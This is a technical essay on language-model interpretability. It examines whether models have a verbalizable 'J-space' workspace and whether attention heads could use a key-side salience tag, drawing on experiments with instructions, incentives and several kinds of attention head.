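Gurnee and colleagues conclude that "some analog of attentional selection is operating", because the same information can enter the J-space or stay out of it depending on the task. They mean selection in the psychological sense, and do not attribute it to particular attention heads. They say they have not identified the mechanism, and they cannot reliably predict whether a new task will use the J-space. They tentatively suggest that a model uses the J-space to pass an intermediate result to whatever process the context calls for, and bypasses it for routine processing.

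In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work, find the comparison with people persuasive in this respect. According to their theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, but the brain can select a piece of information and make it available to many processes at once, including speech and planning. They regard the appearance of "adjective" and of the character counts as direct analogs of this selection. They wrote their commentary after several exchanges with Lindsey, during which the Anthropic team added new experiments, partly in response to their questions.

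One of Dehaene and Naccache's reservations was that people can hold only about three or four items in working memory, far fewer than 25. They suspected that the larger number was inflated because several words can describe one object or scene, and the later list experiments support this. The figure of six unrelated words is closer to the human one, although it depends on counting across many layers.

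The researchers also wanted evidence of competition. In people, attending to one thing can delay awareness of another by hundreds of milliseconds or prevent it, as when viewers fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. The researchers predicted that holding two concepts at once would cause interference in the model, but two concepts hardly interfered with each other. After the experiment with two silent tasks, they noted that a concept interfered moderately with arithmetic, and concluded that the J-space has a limited capacity that may or may not resemble the human one. The weak interference between concepts need not make the model unlike people, who can also keep two simple concepts in mind and have more trouble carrying out two demanding tasks.

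Models and people differ more clearly in their access to the past. Human working memory fades within seconds, but a transformer can use attention to retrieve what it computed at any earlier position, as long as it was at an earlier layer. After colors replace animals in the J-space, the model can still retrieve the animals from their positions in the list. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest that there is less need to maintain the J-space's contents, which may change more abruptly than a person's thoughts.

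In a preliminary experiment, Dehaene and Naccache used sequences proposed by Lindsey in which the first word determines the last. For example, "river" always ends a sequence that starts with "violin", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. They report that ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing sequences with longer gaps, but not those in which the two words were adjacent. If attention can retrieve "violin" from any distance, it is unclear why the gap should matter. Perhaps the attention heads rely on the J-space to find the right word. Or the longer sequences may be harder, so any damage affects them more. Removing random directions of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

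The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects that many of the parallels with the brain follow from the method. The J-lens finds representations that make a model more likely to say something, so they unsurprisingly support verbal reports and reasoning. The objection applies quite well to the naming questions but less well to the line-length experiment, where numbers were most common in a task that did not require the model to write a number.

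The essay also cites an early analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into three groups of layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues note that the transitions are more gradual in some models. Without clear boundaries, the estimate of six words would depend on which layers were included, though the single-layer estimate would be less affected.

### What do models treat as important in ordinary text?

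Most text doesn't come with a question that determines which parts matter. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to use a model's summaries to infer which information it treats as important. The researchers had 13 models summarize documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that as summaries get shorter, a model drops the least important information first. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers on computational linguistics and astrophysics, and transcripts of meetings.

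For each type of document, the researchers compiled questions that a summary might answer, such as which condition a trial treated. They used a language model to answer each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. A summary's score on a question is the proportion of those claims it supports, so a summary that supports three of four claims scores 0.75.

The models included information in a fairly clear order as summaries got longer. Even 10-word summaries of clinical trials tended to include the topic and the condition, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. How often the abstracts discussed a topic did not explain this order. Only 26 per cent of the abstracts discussed adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts consistently included some of that information.

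Each model also chose claims consistently when it summarized the same trials five times. Agreement between its summaries on which claims to include was about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking of questions was even more stable, with an average correlation of 0.98 between runs. But summaries made from randomly selected text correlated at 0.92, so most of that stability comes from averaging over many documents rather than from the models' judgment.

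The researchers then asked the models directly how important each question was, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings matched the summaries only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.33 and a high of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. For example, physicians rated the statistical results of a trial 5.0 and models rated them 4.0 on average, but the priority models gave them in summaries corresponded to only 2.5 on the same scale.

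Some of the mismatch is noise, because the models often gave different ratings when the researchers repeated the request. If two measures have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ (their correlations with themselves across repetitions), noise limits the correlation we can expect between them to about

$$\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

For GPT-4o-mini, the reliabilities were 0.73 for the ratings and 0.98 for the summaries, which limits the correlation to about 0.85. The actual correlation was well below that, at 0.56, so inconsistent ratings only partly explain the low correlation.

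The scoring may account for some of the rest. This comparison used the 200-word summaries, but the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so the models did not have to leave much out. A question with a long answer can also score low, even if the model treats the question as important, because a summary has room for only a few of the answer's claims. This may have happened with the statistical results.

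If a model had one estimate of importance that it could both act on and report, its ratings should match its summaries better than they do. But the model could still have a salience tag that its attention heads respond to and that it cannot describe, much as it can break lines at the right place without numbers entering its J-space.

A prompt can also change which parts of a text a model uses without naming those parts. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small models a claim and a fixed set of sentences, and asked them to judge the claim and select the relevant evidence. Some prompts emphasized evidence for the claim, and others emphasized evidence against it.

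When the prompt emphasized evidence against a claim, Mistral-7B correctly identified 30 per cent of the false claims, up from 11 per cent with a neutral prompt. But it correctly identified only 38 per cent of the true claims, down from 71 per cent, and selected more irrelevant sentences. The prompt seems to have made the model more likely to reject claims rather than better at finding evidence against them. Qwen3-4B, which was much more accurate to begin with, selected evidence about equally well with either prompt.

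## How could a salience tag direct attention heads?

An attention head scores a token by comparing a query with that token's key, so a model could draw heads towards a token by adding the right vector, a salience tag, to its key. Lindsey proposes this briefly, without equations. Working through the arithmetic shows how strong the tag would need to be. When one of his prompts offers a reward, the word order also rules out the most obvious place for the tag.

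### From a tag to an attention weight

Suppose the model adds a tag of strength $a$, along a direction $u$, to the key of token $j$. The score between that key and the query at position $i$ becomes

$$s'_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j + a\,u)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = s_{ij} + \frac{a\,(q_i \cdot u)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The last term is the shift that the tag causes. If the query points partly along $u$, a positive $a$ increases the head's attention to the tagged position and a negative $a$ reduces it. If the query is at right angles to $u$, the tag has no effect, so one tag could affect some heads and not others. With keys of 64 entries, a shift of 2 requires $a\,(q_i \cdot u) = 16$, for example a tag of strength 4 and a query that extends 4 units along $u$.

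Take 100 tokens with equal scores, so that each has 1 per cent of the attention. If a tag shifts the score of one token by $\delta$, its weight becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + 99}$$

A shift of +2 raises the weight from 1 per cent to about 6.9 per cent, and a shift of +4 raises it to about 36 per cent. A shift of −2 lowers it to about 0.14 per cent. Attraction changes the weight much more than repulsion here, because a weight of 1 per cent can fall by at most one percentage point.

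The opposite holds for a token that already dominates. If a head gives a word 90 per cent of its attention, a shift of +2 raises it to about 98 per cent, while a shift of −2 lowers it to about 55 per cent. This would fit the finding that an instruction to focus on a concept adds little to a bare mention, while calling the concept irrelevant takes a lot away. Heads may already attend strongly to any concept in a short prompt, so a tag can lower that attention more than it can raise it.

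In real heads, the first token often gets the largest weight, so the scores do not start out equal. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) finds that every head in Mistral-7B needs a token like this, called a sink. Of the attention that doesn't go to sinks, half goes to the current token and the 64 before it. If a sink takes 80 per cent of the attention and 99 other tokens share the rest equally, each of them gets about 0.2 per cent. Adding 2 to the score of one of these tokens raises its share to only 1.5 per cent, and adding 4 raises it to 10 per cent.

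A tag also has to be selective. If every token carried the same tag, it would shift all of a query's scores by the same amount, and softmax would return the same weights as before.

### From the weight to the trace

The head's OV circuit determines what the extra attention brings with it. Token $j$ contributes

$$\alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. Suppose that a head attending only to "aquariums" would add a component of length 20 along the aquarium concept vector. At a weight of 1 per cent, it adds 0.2. With a shift of +2, it adds about 1.4, and with a shift of −2, about 0.03. Several heads that respond to the same tag would add their contributions together, and later layers could strengthen or cancel the result.

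A head therefore produces the trace only if its queries point along $u$ and its OV circuit copies the concept. A head that responds to the tag but copies only grammatical information would leave the aquarium trace unchanged.

A general mechanism would also need to reach many heads at once. The model could do this by writing the tag into the residual stream along some direction $t$. Each head in later layers would then use its own matrix $W_K$ to turn the tag into a change in the key, $u = W_K t$. For a direct instruction, one layer would have to move information about the word "think" or "don't" to the position of "aquariums", and a later layer would have to respond to the resulting tag. This takes at least two layers of attention. In the copying experiment, the gap between the two instructions typically appears in the second half of the model, which leaves plenty of layers for both steps.

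Shifts of this size can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and directly increased some heads' attention to that document. If a head gave the document 20 per cent of its attention, their strongest setting would raise this to 85 per cent, equivalent to adding about 3.1 to the score of every token in the document. Doing this in 20 selected heads raised the share of correct answers from 59 to 92 per cent.

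The J-lens would probably miss a tag, even though it can show the concept that the tag brings in. A tag changes where heads attend, so its effect on the model's words depends on what the attended tokens contain. It might promote "aquariums" in one text and "Spanish" in another, and the lens's averaging over texts would remove most of these effects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tests a version of the lens that holds attention weights fixed. This version excludes any effect that comes from changing where heads attend, and it works about as well as the standard lens.

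### Do keys contain information about relevance?

There is some evidence that keys carry a salience tag. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base the same passages with either a relevant or an irrelevant question, then compared the keys of the same words. In certain heads, a relevant question moved the keys in a consistent direction. Across four sizes of Qwen3, the differences were largest in the middle and late layers. The questions must have come before the passages, or the keys could not have differed.

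A salience tag would look much like this, but the plots of these shifts show only 26 stretches of text from ten pairs of prompts. Part of the shift could also reflect the question's topic. For example, if a question about art precedes a passage that mentions the Louvre, the key for "Louvre" might contain more about art without containing any general mark of relevance.

The researchers then used keys to steer models towards text that a user had highlighted. In simplified form, they replaced each highlighted key with

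$$k'_j = k_j + g\,P k_j$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the key that lies along certain learned directions, and $g$ sets the strength. The score rises by $g\,(q_i \cdot P k_j)/\sqrt{d_k}$, the same algebra as for a tag. Unlike a tag, though, this edit amplifies something already in the key, so it does nothing to a key with no component along those directions. It made models better at using highlighted text, including text in the middle of long inputs, which models often overlook.

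This shows that changing the keys is enough to redirect a model usefully, but the learned directions may not represent relevance specifically. The method looks for what keys have in common with and without a relevant question, which could include directions that matter in any key. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) instead learns its directions from the difference between keys in relevant and irrelevant contexts. It also edits the values, with a separate setting for the strength of those edits. An instruction could similarly strengthen the aquarium trace by changing the information that heads copy from "aquariums", without changing the attention weights.

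### Which tokens would carry the tag?

Lindsey's proposal doesn't specify which tokens a circuit would tag. The circuit could tag the thinking word, the instruction around it, or the tokens of the sentence the model is writing.

Tagging the word "aquariums" is the simplest option, because heads can then copy the concept directly from its source.

The tag could also be on later parts of the instruction, such as "while you write the sentence" or the period at the end. These tokens come after both "think" and "aquariums", so attention may have brought the concept to their positions. Heads could copy it from there without attending to the original word. Tagging "Think about" would not work the same way, because those tokens come before "aquariums" and cannot contain the concept.

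Lindsey's example puts the tag on the sentence that the model is about to write. The experiment seems to require tokens in that sentence, such as "clock", to attend more to "aquariums". That attention depends on the query at "clock" and the key at "aquariums", so a key-side tag on "clock" does not increase it. The tag instead makes later tokens, such as "wall", attend more to "clock".

It could even work against the trace. Suppose 10 of 100 equally scored tokens belong to the copied sentence, and each has its score raised by 2. Their combined share of the attention rises from 10 to about 45 per cent, while the share of "aquariums" falls from 1 to about 0.6 per cent.

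The tag could still help pass on a trace that other heads have already brought to the sentence. If "clock" contains an aquarium component of length 1 and "wall" gives "clock" 7 per cent of its attention, a head that copies faithfully would add 0.07 at "wall". The trace would have to reach "clock" in an earlier layer, and the first copied token would gain almost nothing. We might expect this relay to make the trace build up over the sentence, but Lindsey reports spikes at particular tokens with no obvious pattern, which gives the idea little support.

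On a more charitable reading of his example, the model could mark the tokens of its own sentence as places where the concept of aquariums should be active. The mark could then change those tokens' queries to match the key of "aquariums". This would produce the right effect, but the mark would no longer be a key-side tag.

### The reward comes too late

Word order is a more serious problem for a tag on the thinking word. Lindsey does not discuss this problem, but it follows from the wording of his prompts and from the rule that a token can draw only on its own position and earlier ones.

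The reward prompt and the punishment prompt are identical through "you will be", and the word "aquariums" comes before that point. All activations at "aquariums", including its key and value at every layer, are therefore the same in both prompts. The key cannot carry a positive tag in one prompt and a negative tag in the other, because the model has not yet processed the word that distinguishes them.

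The same is true of his other incentives. "I will be happy" and "I will be sad" differ only in the last word, and the two donation prompts differ only after "donate to". In all of them, the thinking word comes first, but in direct instructions "Think" or "Don't think" comes before "aquariums".

| Prompts | Where they first differ | Could the key of "aquariums" differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Think / don't think | Before "aquariums" | Yes |
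| Rewarded / punished | After "aquariums" | No |
| Happy / sad | After "aquariums" | No |
| Charity / terrorist organizations | After "aquariums" | No |

So the signal about the reward must be somewhere else. It could be a tag on a later token, such as "rewarded", the period after it, or the final request not to write anything else. For heads to copy the concept of aquariums from those tokens, the tokens would also need to contain it. Or the signal could reach the copied tokens and change their queries. Third, "punished" could attract more attention than "rewarded" does, leaving less for "aquariums" even if neither its key nor the query changed. That would be a poor explanation on its own, because Lindsey found a much smaller gap, or none, when the same two words described a consequence of the user's thoughts.

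The argument also applies to one of the wordings in the lens study. In "X is irrelevant to this task", the concept comes before the word "irrelevant", so the concept's key cannot reflect that word. In "whatever you do, do not think about X", the prohibition comes first and could affect the key. Yet calling a concept irrelevant suppressed it far more than forbidding it did. This example suggests that strong suppression does not depend on tagging the concept's own key, although the study used several wordings of each kind and their word order may vary.

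*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) shows that word order can change which method a model uses. The researchers had Llama-70B pick an item of a certain kind, such as the fruit, from a list. When the question came after the list, the model kept the criterion in the queries of certain heads at the end of the prompt. When the researchers copied these queries from a prompt for one kind of item into a prompt for another, the model chose the item that fit the copied criterion in 86 per cent of cases.

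When the question came before the list, transplanting the queries had almost no effect. The model seemed to check each item while reading and store a flag on the ones that matched. To test this, the researchers replaced the representation of every item with one from a different prompt, chosen so that only one item had been a correct answer in its own prompt. They also transferred activations at the end of the prompt from a run with another question. When they did this in the early to middle layers, the model chose the flagged item, even though that item fit neither question.

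The flag is the closest thing to a salience tag in these experiments. But replacing the whole representation changes both keys and values, so the flag isn't necessarily in the keys. It may also mean only "this answers the question", which is much narrower than "this is worth attending to".

Lindsey's direct instructions resemble the prompts with the question first, and his incentives resemble those with the question last. A model could therefore flag "aquariums" when "Think about" comes before it, and rely on its queries when "you will be rewarded" comes after it. The two kinds of prompt would then produce similar traces through different mechanisms, so the similarity would be weaker evidence for a single tag than Lindsey suggests. If one mechanism handles both, it must use the queries or tokens that come after the whole instruction, because only these are available in every case. Sen Sharma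 and colleagues also found that the two methods can operate in parallel, so a model could use both for the same prompt.

### Control from the queries

The simplest alternative to a key-side tag is a change in the query. If an instruction adds a vector $b\,w$ to the query at a copied token, the score for token $j$ shifts by

$$\frac{b\,(w \cdot k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The model could also change its queries instead of the keys. The key of "aquariums" may already encode that the word is the object of "think about" in both the reward and punishment prompts. After reading "rewarded", the model could add a component to its queries that matches such keys, and after "punished" it could omit or reverse that component. Attention weights alone would not distinguish this from a tag.

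Zhu and colleagues show that such control is possible. They trained one vector to add to a head's queries and another to add to its keys, so that the head would attend more to the relevant document. Adding these vectors in 20 heads raised accuracy from 59 to 67 per cent, and the extra attention came mainly from the sink. The method did not tell the model which document was relevant. The question came after all the documents, so the documents' original keys could not have reflected the question.

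The query vector probably did most of the work. If $d_Q$ and $d_K$ are the two added vectors, the new dot product is

$$(q_i + d_Q) \cdot (k_j + d_K) = q_i \cdot k_j + d_Q \cdot k_j + (q_i + d_Q) \cdot d_K$$

The last term is the same for every token $j$, so softmax cancels it. If the researchers added the vectors before the model encoded each token's position in its queries and keys, however, the term could vary with distance and might not cancel. They trained these vectors to redirect attention, so the result does not show that models normally use such directions.

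Lindsey suggests a similar explanation for another experiment, in which he added the concept vector for a word such as "bread" to the activations on an unrelated sentence. The model could either repeat the sentence or name the word, depending on the request. He thinks the model uses different attention heads for the two requests, or heads that read from different parts of the activations, and points out that models must make this kind of selection all the time. An instruction to think about aquariums could select heads in the same way without anything marking "aquariums" as salient.

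### Other rivals

The proposals differ in what they can explain:

| Mechanism | Instructions | Rewards and punishments | Calling a concept irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-side tag | "Think" attracts heads to the concept and "don't think" repels them | The same, but the tag must sit on tokens after the thinking word | A negative tag repels heads |
| Query-side control | Queries match the concept's key more closely after "think" | The same, since the queries come after the whole prompt | Queries match the concept's key less closely |
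| Indiscriminate copying | Explains why both leave a trace, but not the gap | Explains a trace, but not the gap | Does not explain the drop |
| Preparation to speak | The model gets ready to discuss a topic it should think about | A reward makes the topic more likely to come up | The topic is unlikely to come up |
| Several narrow circuits | One circuit handles direct instructions | Another handles incentives, or turns them into instructions | A third filters out irrelevant material |

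Indiscriminate copying is probably part of the explanation, because softmax never gives an earlier token a weight of exactly zero, which makes such copying hard to avoid in a transformer. It could also explain the gaps if heads copy "punished" or "don't" as well, and this extra content takes up more of the activation and so lowers the cosine similarity. However, Lindsey's control prompts contain similar negative words without producing the full gap, which is evidence against this explanation.

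Preparation to speak explains what the model is doing but not how. A model about to discuss aquariums must still bring the concept to the current position, and it could use a tag or a change in its queries to do so. Also, under this explanation, if a ban makes a model less likely to discuss a concept, the concept should become much less active than after a bare mention, but it did not in the lens study.

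Lindsey's experiments give one reason to take several narrow circuits seriously. In one, he put a word into Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Adding the word's concept vector to earlier activations made the model more likely to accept the word as intentional, and this worked best slightly past the middle of the model. Two of his other experiments worked best about two thirds of the way through, which shows that tasks that seem closely related can depend on different layers. The experiments tested whether the model could detect its own states, so they do not show that instructions and rewards use separate circuits.

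Separate circuits could explain nearly any pattern of results, which makes them a weak explanation. They don't explain why incentives and instructions have such similar effects, unless the circuits share a last step. For example, one circuit might interpret "Think about aquariums" and another might interpret the promise of a reward, and both could then change the same queries. We could count these as separate mechanisms for interpreting the prompt or as one mechanism for changing the queries.

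### Why would a model learn this?

Models are presumably seldom asked to think silently about aquariums while copying a sentence about a clock, and thinking about aquariums doesn't change the correct output, so training would have nothing to reinforce. This supports Lindsey's suspicion that the mechanism developed for talking about a topic on request.

This would be useful when, for example, a model is asked to write an essay on aquariums. Many of the essay's words, such as "the" and "however", have nothing to do with aquariums, but the model has to return to the topic after each of them. Keeping the concept available throughout would help it do so. A model offered a bonus for mentioning aquariums would also need to keep returning to the topic, which could explain why incentives and instructions have similar effects.

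This account explains why a model would have a mechanism for staying on topic better than it explains why that mechanism would tag keys. Changing the queries would keep an essay on topic just as well, and it would work wherever the topic appeared in the request. A tag, though, lets every later position respond to it without working out again what the user wanted, provided that the model knew what mattered by the time it read the tagged token.

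## Which known attention heads do part of this job?

Removing 1 per cent of the attention heads in the middle layers of a Claude model makes the model much less likely to report a concept that researchers have added to its activations. These heads copy concepts from one token to another. A salience mechanism would need to do this too, and would also need to respond to instructions and make heads attend more to some tokens than to others. Researchers have found heads that do each of these things, but mostly in other models and on narrower tasks than keeping an unrelated word active while writing.

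### Heads that spread concepts between tokens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues call these broadcast heads. They identified them from the heads' weights, without recording where any head attends. For each head, they multiplied J-lens vectors by the matrices of its OV circuit and took two measurements. One was gain, which compares how strongly the head passes on J-lens vectors $v$ and random directions $r$ of the same length:

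$$\text{gain} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_v \lVert W_O W_V v \rVert}{\operatorname{mean}_r \lVert W_O W_V r \rVert}$$

The other was label preservation, which measures whether the vector for "spider" is still closer to "spider" than to any other word after the head has copied it. A vector scores 1 if its own word is the closest match, 1/2 if it is the second closest, and so on. The team compared the average score with the average for random directions, so that a head that copies everything equally well scores zero.

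They ranked the heads by gain and by label preservation, and kept the worse of each head's two ranks. A head that came 3rd for gain and 40th for label preservation would count as 40th. The best 1 per cent of heads in the layers where the lens works well became the broadcast heads. Most broadcast heads are in the first half of those layers.

The team then set the output of these heads to zero at every token. As a control, they did the same to equally large sets of random heads from the same layers. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the lens's output stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent in the control. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent in the control. But the model's rate of reporting a planted concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while it rose slightly in the control.

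The broadcast heads carry much of what the J-space contains, and the model needs them to report a planted concept. However, the selection used only the OV circuits, and the ablation removed each head's whole output, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the text and copied every concept it found could have passed the same tests. The experiments don't show what determines where these heads attend, which is what Lindsey's hypothesis is about.

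### Heads that tell other heads where not to attend

In an older circuit, one set of heads controls the attention of another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzed how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model gets about 80 per cent of such sentences right.

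At the end of the sentence, "name-mover" heads attend to a name and copy it into the prediction. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), attend to the second "John" and write information about it into the residual stream at the last token. This changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". Part of the information from the S-inhibition heads is a pointer, which encodes where "John" is in the sentence rather than the name itself.

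Wang and colleagues found this with a form of activation patching that changes only the connection between two chosen components. Ablation alone can be misleading in this circuit because, when the researchers removed some heads, others partly compensated. A small drop in performance therefore does not show that a head was unimportant.

S-inhibition heads steer other heads away from a word, which is something like what "don't think about aquariums" would require. But they respond to a repeated name rather than to an instruction. Wang and colleagues studied them on one kind of sentence and acknowledge that they don't understand what makes these heads attend where they do. Nobody has shown whether the heads that make a forbidden word less likely in Mann and colleagues' experiment work the same way.

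### Heads that select by meaning

Sen Sharma and colleagues use the name "filter heads" for the Llama-70B heads whose queries hold the criterion for choosing from a list. These heads respond to a request. Copying the queries of one head at a time often had too little effect, so the researchers trained an on/off switch for each head to find a small set whose queries, copied together, changed the answer. For picking an item from a list, the set contained 79 heads, less than 2 per cent of the model's total.

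The researchers ablated these heads by letting them bring information to the last token only from the very start of the text. Accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent on questions the model had previously answered correctly, compared with 99.6 per cent when they did the same to random heads.

The heads are fairly general. Heads that the researchers had identified using objects also selected people by profession in 84 per cent of cases, landmarks by country in 58 per cent and people by nationality in 50 per cent. When the researchers combined two queries by adding the one for fruit to the one for vehicles, the model picked a fruit or a vehicle in 65 per cent of cases.

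But the filter heads failed almost completely at choosing a rhyming word (4 per cent). The model barely relied on them for other tasks. With the relevant heads ablated, it still counted the items of a given kind correctly in 90 per cent of cases and recognized whether the list contained one in 99 per cent.

A filter head could select "aquariums" because the prompt says to think about it only if the keys encoded the word's role in the prompt. Filter heads seem to use keys that mostly encode what a word means. In prompts where the question came after the list, the researchers replaced every item's representation with one of the same word from a neutral text. Accuracy stayed at 96 per cent, so the items' original context hardly mattered.

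When the question came first, the same replacement reduced accuracy to 46 per cent. This supports the earlier evidence that, with this word order, the model flags matching items as it reads them. The researchers have not identified the heads that write or read these flags.

### Attention sinks that tag other tokens

In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that some attention sinks "catch, tag, and release" tokens. Many tokens attend strongly to the sink and receive the same vector from it. This vector is the tag, and the tokens carry it into later layers, where other heads can respond to it.

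One paper gives a small example with two layers of attention. The input is a list of numbers containing a separator, and the model has to average the numbers after the separator. For the input 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 4. Each item in the list starts out as a pair whose second entry is the tag. A number $x$ starts as $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is very large.

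In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their pairs. A number after the separator therefore has a score of $(-1)(-s) = s$ with it, far higher than with any other number, and gives it almost all of its attention. The head's value matrix drops the first entry and reverses the sign of the second, so the number receives roughly $(0, s)$. The head's output adds to what is already there:

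| Token | Before the first layer | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Number before the separator | $(x, -1)$ | $(x, 0)$ |
| Separator | $(0, -s)$ | About $(0, 0)$ |
| Number after the separator | $(x, -1)$ | About $(x, s-1)$ |

Numbers before the separator cannot attend to it, so they receive only $(0, 1)$ from one another. In the second layer, the keys depend only on the tag. The last token attends equally to every tagged number and almost not at all to anything else. The value matrix copies the number itself, so the result is the average of 2, 4 and 6.

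This is a complete key-side tag, written through values in one layer and read through keys in the next. The theorem proves only that these particular weights solve the task, and another set of weights might solve it without a tag. The abstract goes further than the theorem by stating that simple tasks like averaging "necessitate" this mechanism.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that a head in layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium has two attention sinks. The head's outputs at other tokens grouped by which sink each token attended to, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. This shows that the information persists, but not that the model uses it.

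The experiment compared three ways of removing half of the model's weights, rather than ablating the sinks directly. The two methods that destroyed some of the sinks also left the model less able to learn from examples in its prompt, and with one method it did not benefit from examples at all. These methods change the whole model, so the damage may not come from losing the sinks.

The sink at the first token probably has a different function. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated individual heads in three models and found that removing those with the strongest first-token sinks had minimal effect on a broad test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues accept that this sink may just give a head somewhere to attend when it has nothing to contribute. Their proposal is about sinks that appear later and depend on the text.

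In their example, the tag marks a stretch of text rather than its importance, and no instruction influences it. But in the copying experiment, a token at the end of the instruction could act as such a sink and give every token of the copied sentence the same vector. If that vector contained the aquarium concept, the tag would be the trace that Lindsey measured. This explanation does not fit very well, because the trace is uneven and a sink should affect all the tokens about equally.

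### Heads that favor the same important text

If important text carries a tag that many heads respond to, those heads should attend to the same places. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found something like this in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Most heads spread their attention over the whole reasoning, but some, called receiver heads, keep attending to a few sentences, often from much earlier.

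Researchers found receiver heads by calculating how much attention each sentence received from later text through a given head, and then the kurtosis of those amounts. Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis generally attended most to the same sentences. Ablating receiver heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads.

However, random heads also favored the same sentences to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.45. Several heads could favor an untagged sentence because it states the plan for the solution and they all use that plan. Separating a tag from useful content would require changing a sentence's keys while leaving its values alone. The published tests of receiver heads only record attention or remove whole heads, and they don't vary the instructions. Receiver heads favored single sentences more strongly in a model trained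 to reason than in its base model, which suggests that training can strengthen such a preference.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses receiver heads to find influential sentences and separately classifies each sentence by what it does, such as planning, checking or calculating. An influential sentence can be any of these types, so measuring influence alone does not show why the heads attend to it.

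Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar preference in question answering. They call the heads that attend most to the one document containing the answer "contextual heads", and they later changed these heads' queries and keys. Of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, only 37 gave that document more than 10 per cent of their attention on average. The top head gave it 29 per cent when the model answered correctly and 11 per cent when it answered wrongly.

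The model depends on these heads. When Zhu and colleagues suppressed the top 20 heads' attention to the relevant document, accuracy fell from 59 to 32 per cent, close to the 28 per cent measured without that document in the prompt. Raising the attention of a few random heads, rather than these, improved accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues also trained vectors to increase this attention, which they call focus directions, but these are less general than the heads. They tested the directions on other tasks with long inputs, adding or subtracting them in either 10 or 20 heads, which gave four versions to compare with the unmodified model. At least one version beat it in 34 of 48 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because even random changes would have a good chance of producing an improvement in four attempts. In the model where they first found the heads, the best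 version raised the average score from 54.3 to 54.6 on inputs of 32,000 tokens, and every version lowered it on inputs of 64,000. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each task may need its own directions because what counts as relevant differs between tasks, but a general salience tag would have to work across all of them.

### Heads that direct visual attention

Images make it easier to see where a model attends. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, comic strips with six panels and asked what was happening in each one. They scored every head by how much attention it paid to the panel in question:

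$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

Here $A_{k,k}$ is the attention from the last token of the prompt to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. Of the 1,152 heads, the researchers took the 100 with the highest scores, then added a large number to their attention scores for one panel and subtracted it from their attention scores for the others. The model then described the chosen panel in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent when the same change was made to random heads. Applying the change to every head produced gibberish.

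The method also worked in three other model families, with success rates of 63 to 69 per cent. It worked much less well in two LLaVA models and hardly at all in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that the heads develop only when a model's image-processing part is trained together with its language part.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, question whether steering identifies special heads. They used the same model but different images, mostly four photos in a grid, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose when they steered heads towards the correct photo rather than a wrong one. The heads they selected with the gaze score had almost no effect on average. None of their 12 sets of heads steered the model better than random sets from the same layers. The effect of a single random set ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, and Gandikota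 and Bau had compared their heads with only one.

This shows that redirecting a set of heads can change an answer even if the model does not normally rely on those heads. It does not refute the result for comic strips, where the model described panels in its own words. Kadir and Sonntag also note that several sets seemed to differ from random ones in a pilot with weaker steering.

Kadir and Sonntag tested which heads the model needs by masking them, which stopped them from attending to the image. Masking the heads they had selected with the gaze score made almost no difference. Masking heads that attend from the words of a request, such as "Find the truck", to the right region of the image lowered the probability of a correct answer by about 0.12, while masking random sets of heads had almost no effect. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used similar requests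 to find its "visual retrieval heads". When the researchers masked those heads, attention to the requested object disappeared and the model drew its box in the wrong place.

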